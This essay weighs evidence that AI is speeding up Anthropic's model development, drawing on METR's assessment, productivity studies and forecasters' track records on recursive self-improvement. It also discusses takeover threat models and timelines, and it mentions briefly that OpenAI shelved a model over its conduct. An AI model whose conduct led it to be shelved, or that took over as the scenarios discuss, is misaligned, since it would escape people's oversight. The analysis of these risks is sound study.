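METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models for free. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

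METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR calls this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

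Including unreleased internal models also raises the estimate, from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one big jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. That is much harder to argue when the internal models are included.

Readers cannot check most of the remaining evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR admits that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that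 a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

For everyone outside the two organisations, then, the assessment is partly a measurement and partly expert testimony. One reason to trust the testimony is that METR did not simply repeat Anthropic's public claims. In a document released in August, Anthropic told the public that the gain from AI was large but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the company had passed two overall. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

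Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two to define "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company may therefore have had a motive to report a number just below two, whereas critics who suspect hype would expect it to exaggerate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

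### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Faster progress is evidence of RSI only if AI helped cause it. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If that means 80 per cent of the extra speed, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic removed the reasons for the 80 per cent figure, among other evidence.

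In a reply to METR's assessment, posted in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (started in 2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests another cause: Anthropic may have benefited later than OpenAI from the training method behind reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Frontier AI progress roughly doubled its pace in 2024, when OpenAI introduced these models. Epoch AI found the same acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and also linked it to reasoning models. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by about the same factor, but only about a year later. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's acceleration, because the AI agents of 2024 were not good enough.

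A statement by Anthropic gives this idea some support. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as saying that the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic had interviewed the people who made the advances, and they had worked with an earlier, less capable generation of models.

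Even if people produced the jump to Mythos, AI could still be responsible for the fast progress after it. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that the points fit a single jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. If AI caused only the steeper slope, the acceleration due to AI would be smaller but still considerable. METR, which saw much more evidence than the chart, thinks AI is responsible for most of the current pace.

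If Anthropic was only catching up with a training method, its pace should now stay level, as OpenAI's did after 2024, and OpenAI should not speed up again just because its agents improve. If AI assistance caused Anthropic's speedup, every company with good agents should speed up, including those that already had reasoning models. An assessment of OpenAI with the same access would be a good test of these two explanations.

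METR also reports that AI cannot yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". Recursive self-improvement in the broad sense is therefore under way at Anthropic if METR is right about the cause, but no AI system there is designing its own successor.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

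Researchers may have to work much more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that AI must already be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence.

The first separates software from hardware. A model's capability depends on the compute used to train it, multiplied by the effect of better algorithms and designs. Training compute grew no faster than before, so software must account for the whole speed-up. If software used to supply a share s of all progress, and overall progress is now a times as fast, then:

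software speed-up = 1 + (a − 1)/s

With a = 2, this gives 3 if software previously accounted for half of all progress and 2.5 if it accounted for two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

The second step accounts for the compute that experiments need. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally and can partly replace each other, so research output grows with the square root of labour. Doubling software progress then takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

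The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a laboratory needs more and more labour to keep up its new pace. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because the acceleration has already lasted several months.

This tenfold gain would be worth more than ten times as many staff. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. They would do everything ten times as fast, without the extra meetings and duplicated work of a larger team.

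The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows how large the initial speed-up in labour would have to be, before the third step.

| Assumption | Speed-up of labour needed |
|---|---|
| Progress doubles, software used to supply half of it, and labour and compute matter equally | 9 times |
| Software used to supply two-thirds of progress | 6.3 times |
| Labour matters twice as much as compute | 5.2 times |
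| Compute matters twice as much as labour | 27 times |
| Labour replaces compute easily (an elasticity of substitution of 2.58) | 5.8 times |
| Labour replaces compute poorly (an elasticity of 0.5) | No amount would be enough |
| Overall progress is 1.4 times as fast, not twice | 3.2 times |

The choice between METR's figures of 1.9 and 1.4 thus matters more than most of the assumptions about how research works. If the elasticity is 0.5, extra labour could at most double research output, so it could not have tripled software progress. Either compute is a weaker bottleneck than that elasticity implies, or something other than labour caused part of the acceleration.

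The third step is even more sensitive. Suppose that software efficiency used to triple every year and that returns to research, r in the growth model, are 1. Six months of software progress at twice the old pace would raise the required increase in labour from 4-fold to 12-fold, and six months at three times the old pace would raise it from 9-fold to 81-fold. If r is 2, the required increases are about 7-fold and 27-fold. An 81-fold increase is hard to believe, so anyone who accepts the rest of the model should conclude that the pace of software progress rose less than threefold or that good ideas have been easier to find than the model assumes.

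Ten is therefore a reasonable guess within a very wide range, and Cotra says substantially more or less is plausible. It is much safer to conclude that researchers' labour sped up by more than progress did. This follows if labour is only one of the things that progress depends on and AI caused the acceleration by adding to that labour.

Cotra adds that the estimate fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models speed them up about twelvefold. But people are not very good at judging their own speedup.

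### How well engineers judge their own speed

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of how AI tools affect programmers' speed. The trial is described by METR on a page hosted by 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education site. Sixteen experienced programmers brought 246 real tasks from large, mature open-source projects that they had known for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. The programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI. The confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 per cent longer, so it is fairly clear that AI slowed them down, but not by how much.

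The developers nevertheless believed, on average, that AI had reduced the time their work took by roughly a fifth. It had actually increased that time by about a fifth, so they overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

This trial is the best experimental evidence for the overconfidence explanation, although it concerns everyday work and not forecasts about AI. It also involved only 16 people, who used AI that is now well over a year out of date.

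METR (2026) tried to update the result with a larger study that began in August 2025. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new recruits took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more, so both intervals include zero.

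METR does not trust these figures, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had not submitted some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If half of a developer's tasks are like that and AI makes no difference to the others, a trial that includes only the others will show no benefit, even though AI has cut the developer's total working time almost in half. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

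METR thinks developers probably worked faster with AI by early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster. It gets harder to find people who will work without AI for an experiment as AI becomes more useful.

Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's judgement. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how AI had changed their work. They reported a median speed-up of 3 times, but a median gain in the value of their work of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. Counting the time saved can overstate how useful AI was, for example when a researcher uses it to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days but that the project hardly needs.

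METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have overcorrected. Seven people answered ten times or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could inspect the work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

Anthropic has also relied on staff surveys. Its February 2026 risk report cited one in arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. In May, METR criticised the survey's small sample, question framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of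 "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the report depended heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not made public.

In this case the company used its engineers' opinions to show that AI could not yet do their jobs. Engineers can overestimate or underestimate what AI adds to their work, so a critic cannot assume that the true figure is always lower than the one they report.

Outsiders were sceptical by the time Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict reading of the claim, under which Anthropic should be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour without it. The essay calls a gain that large very unlikely. Cotra's estimate, made several months later with newer models in mind, is more than twice as large.

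Counting code is less subjective. Anthropic reported that each of its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output if each line is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with these assumptions. The one about quality is the easiest to doubt, since AI can readily produce long-winded code.

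METR's estimate of 1.9 comes from models' test scores and its finding about training compute from internal data, so neither depends on self-report. The fourfold and twelvefold gains rest only on self-report. Cotra's tenfold figure comes from the test scores and a set of assumptions, so an error in the staff's reports would not refute it, though it would remove one source of support. The 80 per cent attributed to AI rests partly on self-report, since METR saw internal data but also interviewed the people whose work it was assessing.

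### What AI has added to discoveries and software

If AI makes researchers and programmers much more productive, they should be producing more discoveries and software. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks for a change of pace around January 2026, using public records up to August. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that some errors probably remain.

The clearest change was in the number of security flaws disclosed. The maintainers of OpenSSL, software that encrypts internet traffic, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in just over seven months of 2026. For cURL, a tool for transferring data, the number rose from 9 to 36 in less than half a year. The totals for Firefox and Microsoft also rose sharply. Attackers' use of flaws grew much more slowly, perhaps because exploiting them takes time or because many of the new flaws matter less.

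Mathematics had accelerated somewhat by August. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July, and AI had helped to solve three problems from well-known lists. But the number of papers is weak evidence of their value, and solutions to famous problems were too rare to show a trend. The evidence became much stronger after the exponential time hypothesis was refuted in October and the Riemann hypothesis was proved in November.

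The third category, finding more efficient algorithms, is the closest to what RSI needs, and METR found no clear acceleration in it. METR examined seven long-running efforts, including a standard solver for optimisation problems, the chess program Stockfish, and two contests to train a small AI model as quickly as possible. In one contest, competitors have cut the time to train a language model to the level of GPT-2 by a factor of about 700 since 2019. AI contributed five of the improvements, but they account for a fairly small share of the total speedup. In the other contest, an AI system cut the record time by about 23 per cent, which is not unusual for that contest.

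METR found this puzzling, since researchers had reported in January that a simple AI system could beat the best known results on five optimisation problems at very little cost. It suggests several explanations. People have spent enormous sums using AI to look for security flaws, and may have spent far less using it on chess programs. AI may also be better suited to some problems than others, or the companies may be making their best discoveries in private. Anthropic has limited how much its public Fable 5 model helps with building frontier AI, so outsiders in these contests may have worse tools than its own staff.

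The gains that AI companies have disclosed are modest. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, its system for discovering algorithms, had made an important part of the software behind its Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped make its text generation over 15 per cent more efficient. A company could accumulate many such gains, but no single one comes close to doubling the pace of progress.

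Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap in ordinary software. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Writing code is only one stage of making a product that people want, and much of the gain seems to be lost in the later stages.

That finding counts against treating Anthropic's eightfold increase in code as an eightfold increase in research. It is weaker evidence against METR's main estimate, which already measures finished models. The public record of algorithms is a more serious reason for doubt. If AI researchers were generally finding improvements two or three times as fast, we would expect to see some sign of it in contests where anyone can use AI. Secrecy could explain why we don't, but no one can confirm that while the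 work stays secret.

The evidence makes it likely that Anthropic is improving its models faster than before and that AI is a substantial part of the reason. For well-specified tasks, a fair central estimate is that progress is twice as fast, though 1.4 times is a serious possibility. It is unclear how far this speedup extends to less well-specified work. Many of the tests behind the index are also close to saturation, which makes further gains harder to measure.

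### A faster pace or a rising one

A doubling of the pace of progress does not show that the pace will keep rising. Suppose each software gain lets AI do enough extra research to produce a further gain half as large. Each gain people make then leads to further gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of its size, for a total of twice the original gain. Progress settles at twice the pace people could manage alone. If each gain instead leads to another two-thirds as large, progress settles at three times the human-only pace. It keeps accelerating on its own only if each gain leads to another at least as large.

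The doubling that METR found could therefore come from a feedback loop with half the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration, or from a much stronger loop that started only recently. Researchers would need to know whether the pace is still rising to tell which, and one year of scattered model releases is too little data.

A rough calculation with Cotra's figure is also inconclusive. dprkay reads METR's chart as showing that Anthropic's models now gain about 29 points a year on the index. If AI had raised researchers' productivity tenfold within a year, each point would have added about 8 per cent to productivity. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at about 15 per cent per point, or about 7 per cent if software improves as fast as the highest estimates suggest. The 8 per cent figure falls between these thresholds, and the comparison assumes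 that Anthropic's index has the same scale as the one the economists used.

Davidson, whose work at Forethought gave one of the main arguments for a software explosion, draws the same distinction. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Davidson considers each part of the loop in turn:

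- A moderate improvement in models seems to have increased the amount of useful research labour a great deal, so this part is much stronger than Davidson used to think.
- Extra labour apparently doubled the pace without compute getting in the way. That rules out the strictest views of the compute bottleneck. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, which Davidson always considered the more plausible version, and some of the best improvements may appear only when companies train larger models.
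- Progress may also have become easier for a given amount of research, for example because of new training methods. This part looks a little stronger than before.

Anyone who accepts that progress has sped up has to view at least one part more favourably. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause, the speedup came mostly from new training methods and much less from AI labour. METR's findings would then be weak evidence about whether compute limits what extra AI researchers can achieve, because there would have been few of them.

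Cotra is more alarmed and argues that extending the trend would bring superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic removed the details. Davidson thinks the evidence "still could go either way". He adds that fully automated research would make progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration, and that people are not ready for that either.

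The pace of AI research matters for the risk of AI takeover mainly because people need time to find and correct faults in their systems. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safe, which would have given some evidence of whether safety work is keeping up. Anthropic withdrew that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

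## How forecasts by believers and sceptics have fared

To call engineers overconfident is partly to make a claim about their calibration, which dated predictions can test. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise at every other level of confidence. Overconfident forecasters are wrong more often than their stated probabilities imply.

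Measuring calibration takes many forecasts with probabilities attached, and the famous ones are few and usually lack probabilities. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven of the most prominent public predictions about AI. By 4 September 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Amodei's that it would write 90 per cent of code. Five results are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 72 per cent. The most prominent predictions also tend to be the boldest, so they fail more often than a typical forecast by the same people.

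### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project offers a better test because its forecasters publish probabilities and revise them in public. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described in detail how AI could go from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, but many readers took the title as a firm prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought there was an even chance of an intelligence explosion, had already slipped to 2028, and his co-authors' medians were later still. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which leaves about one chance in five that events would move even faster.

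The group's forecast dates moved later over the rest of 2025. Eli Lifland's median date for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything went from 2031 in April to 2035 in November. The group had found errors in its forecasting model, and METR's trial had shown that AI slowed experienced programmers down.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with events. The quantities they could measure had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, was 74.5 per cent in mid-2025, against a predicted 85 per cent. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, was slightly higher than predicted. But AI was speeding up AI research by less than predicted, and RSI depends on that quantity more than on any other. Lifland and Kokotajlo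 were grading their own predictions, but they chose a method of averaging that gave them a worse grade than another would have.

The dates then began to move earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported only slightly earlier dates and said that better models and evidence had made them somewhat more confident.

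Less than three months later they moved their forecasts much earlier. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of such a system arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

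Their biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. They calculated from it that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up reached five months earlier than in "AI 2027". In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Events given a 4 per cent chance by well-calibrated forecasters should happen about once in 25 times, so one surprise proves little, and METR's estimate may itself be too high. But this surprise concerned the most important quantity in the forecasters' model, just after they had become more confident in it, so their range was probably too narrow. If so, they were too sure that AI would not speed up research so soon, which is the opposite of the overconfidence they are usually accused of.

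The new dates come from several rough methods. Extending the recent pace with no further acceleration gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Extending the productivity gains reported by staff gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. The median is later if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May. Several of these methods use the same recent evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A reader can also accept the first estimate without believing in self-sustaining acceleration, because it assumes none and doesn't cover what happens after the superhuman researcher arrives.

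A good forecaster's dates should move as evidence comes in, but nobody should be able to predict the direction. This group's dates moved later in 2025 and then earlier three times in a row in 2026, which is weak evidence that they reacted too slowly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises many of the people who revised their forecasts in November for the same slowness. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, and he suggests that METR's findings should not have surprised anyone.

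### Other forecasts from November

Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind in November and explained why at length. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and he had argued for a year and a half that models were limited in their usefulness because they learned poorly on the job. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

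Progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in September 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Patel accepts that AI still shows little ability to ask deep new questions, but he argues that this matters less in AI research, where laboratories need methods that work and can do without new theory. He also cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26 per cent of the company's research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February.

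The comparison with mathematics supports the claim that AI can take over much of AI research. It gives weaker support for continued acceleration, because new training methods, unlike proofs, need a data centre to test them.

Patel had publicly stressed the limits of AI, so his reversal deserves more weight than another forecast from a lifelong believer. But his forecast and the AI Futures Project's both rely on METR's assessment, so if METR has overestimated the speed-up, both lose support.

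Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, saw the same evidence and still expects a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a software-driven explosion in the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives over 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil doubts that better AI could keep extracting progress from a fixed stock of computers and data through many orders of magnitude, which is part of the dispute about returns and bottlenecks. Mowshowitz, who falls between the two, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting.

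The outcome will not show decisively whether Kokotajlo or Erdil is the better forecaster. Suppose Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion by 2029 at 55 per cent and Erdil puts it at 20. If no explosion happens by then, Erdil will have given that outcome 80 per cent and Kokotajlo 45, so someone who trusts them equally today should favour Erdil by a little under two to one. If an explosion does happen, the same person should favour Kokotajlo by nearly three to one. Erdil has also made shorter-term predictions. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

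### What panels of forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP, which asks AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events) for numerical predictions about AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares some of the panel's forecasts with what happened. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and includes his own misses.

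| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32 per cent (Todd, higher than most) | 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23 per cent (Todd, well above average) | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
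| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help, by the end of 2025 | 4 per cent (most forecasters) | 5.7 per cent |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months, which fits the ledger's list of famous misses. Amodei's forecast about code had not come true by the date he gave, but by mid-2026 Claude was writing most of the code at his company.

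AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. Todd himself gave it a 7 per cent chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the progress, and the prominent sceptic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

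On the pace of capabilities, the people closest to the engineering were too optimistic by months, while many outsiders were too pessimistic by years. This is some evidence against the overconfidence explanation. But the five misses in the table are related. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, and anyone who guessed that it would fade got several questions wrong for that one reason. Todd also has a stake in the verdict, having argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would not have had a large effect on employment or economic output by now.

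### The sceptics' own predictions

Sceptics seldom attach dates or probabilities to their claims, which makes those claims harder to prove wrong. In a 2025 essay, Newport counted himself among the critics who argue that AI progress "is stalling well short of superintelligence". He added that the best coding models seemed to struggle to consistently produce anything beyond basic demonstrations.

Progress did not stall in 2026. Newport's remark about code was doubtful even when he made it, since Anthropic had reported in September 2025 that its coding tool was bringing in over $500 million a year, which is probably more than customers would pay for demonstrations. He also wrote that nobody knew how to make AI powerful enough to build new cutting-edge computer systems on its own. That claim has held up better, because METR found that AI at Anthropic still needs people for the most important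 parts of training a model.

El Louadi, a professor of management in Tunis, makes a more careful case in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025). The paper checked the argument for an intelligence explosion against the record of 2023 to 2025 and found no case of sustained self-improvement. People had devised every major advance in model design, and progress followed smooth curves that depended on how much compute companies bought.

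Much of this was right as a description of those years. Anthropic later said that the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview came from human research. But El Louadi also argued that returns were diminishing, because annual gains on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose almost fivefold. This is not good evidence, because MMLU scores cannot go above 100 per cent and gains had to shrink as models approached that limit, however fast AI was improving. The paper also found no acceleration of any kind, although Epoch AI's measures show that progress sped up in 2024.

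El Louadi concluded that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical. But for nearly all of that time no machine could do useful AI research, so both proponents and sceptics should have expected no explosion. Only evidence from the last year or two can favour one side over the other, and in 2026 METR found that AI was probably responsible for much of a doubling in Anthropic's pace. Nobody has yet shown that this acceleration sustains itself, so a narrower form of El Louadi's central claim still holds.

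On takeover, the paper says that rates of catastrophic failure had fallen by orders of magnitude year after year, which counts against the idea that misalignment must become intractable. But OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's conduct, which suggests the trend is not so reassuring.

### A century of failed apocalypses

Another argument for scepticism is that people have often wrongly expected technology to destroy civilisation. Ben Landau-Taylor recounts the history in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly from the air. The Second World War killed about 7 per cent of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which soldiers fought with pikes and muskets. In 1968 the zoologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in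 the 1970s, and in 1972 *The Limits to Growth* warned of exhausted resources and lethal pollution. Fears about nuclear war shifted from worldwide radiation to "nuclear winter", in which soot from burning cities would block out the sun.

According to Landau-Taylor, thinkers keep making the same mistake. They show that a catastrophe is possible in principle, and then they or their popularisers leap to the claim that it is coming soon. Elaborate models hide the leap, and the public waits twenty or thirty years before losing interest. He thinks fear of AI follows the same pattern, down to the explanation that "AI 2027" never firmly predicted 2027.

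This is a fair reason to start with a low probability for any popular prophecy of doom, but it does not refute one. Landau-Taylor does not claim that it does, since he accepts that technology grows more destructive over time and wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits. Some prophecies may also have failed because people acted on the warning. For example, the forecasts of lethal pollution partly described what would happen if nobody acted, and most wealthy countries made industry clean up its waste in the 1970s.

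There is a further reply: survivors can only ever observe failed forecasts of extinction. Imagine 1,000 civilisations that each face ten dangers. If every danger has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, about 350 civilisations survive all ten. If every danger has a 0.1 per cent chance, about 990 do. The survivors in both cases look back on exactly the same record, ten prophecies of extinction and no extinctions, so the record alone cannot tell them how lucky they were. (More civilisations survive in the safer case, so someone might count survival itself as evidence of safety. Whether observers may reason about their own existence in that way is a disputed question in probability theory.)

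The reply applies only to forecasts of disasters that nobody would have survived. Many people would have survived the famines Ehrlich predicted, and those famines did not happen. An AI takeover might leave survivors too. Past failures are therefore still a reason to distrust predictions of imminent disaster, even though we can infer little about the chance of a future extinction from the absence of past ones.

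Forecasts of recursive self-improvement should be compared with earlier forecasts about AI. Specialists have believed before that they were close to general intelligence, and long periods of disappointment followed. Those failures are a good reason for caution, but forecasts from the last two years have mostly underestimated progress.

### What nobody has tested yet

The forecasts whose dates have passed concern the pace of AI capabilities: test scores, revenue, mathematics and, more recently, how much AI speeds up a laboratory's research. Nobody has been able to score a forecast of self-sustaining acceleration, because no laboratory has fully automated its research. "AI 2027" predicts fairly ordinary progress at first and an intelligence explosion only later, so checking its early predictions does not test the later ones. Its *Takeoff Forecast* says it had to use intuitive judgement about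 the speed of an explosion because "there simply isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively".

A good record of forecasting the pace of progress should still raise trust in a forecaster's view of acceleration, but only modestly, because people who reject an intelligence explosion, such as Lambert, also expected fast progress. Suppose someone gave self-sustaining acceleration a 20 per cent chance at the start of 2026, and thinks the year's progress was 1.6 times as likely if such acceleration is coming as if it is not. They should now give it about a 29 per cent chance.

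Trust in forecasts of takeover should rise less. Say the same person thinks the chance of takeover is 30 per cent with an explosion and 10 per cent without one. Moving from 20 to 29 per cent on the explosion raises their estimate of takeover only from 14 to 16 per cent. Predicting test scores well shows no particular insight into whether a capable system would want power, or whether armies and governments could stop it. (Faster progress may be a reason to raise the 30 per cent itself, but that does not depend on anyone's forecasting record.)

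The newest forecasts may also be hard to score. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a late arrival will not count as a miss if companies or governments slow down. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz himself calls it a realistic possibility, though unlikely, that humanity will lose control of its future during 2027, so a year without a takeover would be little evidence against his forecast.
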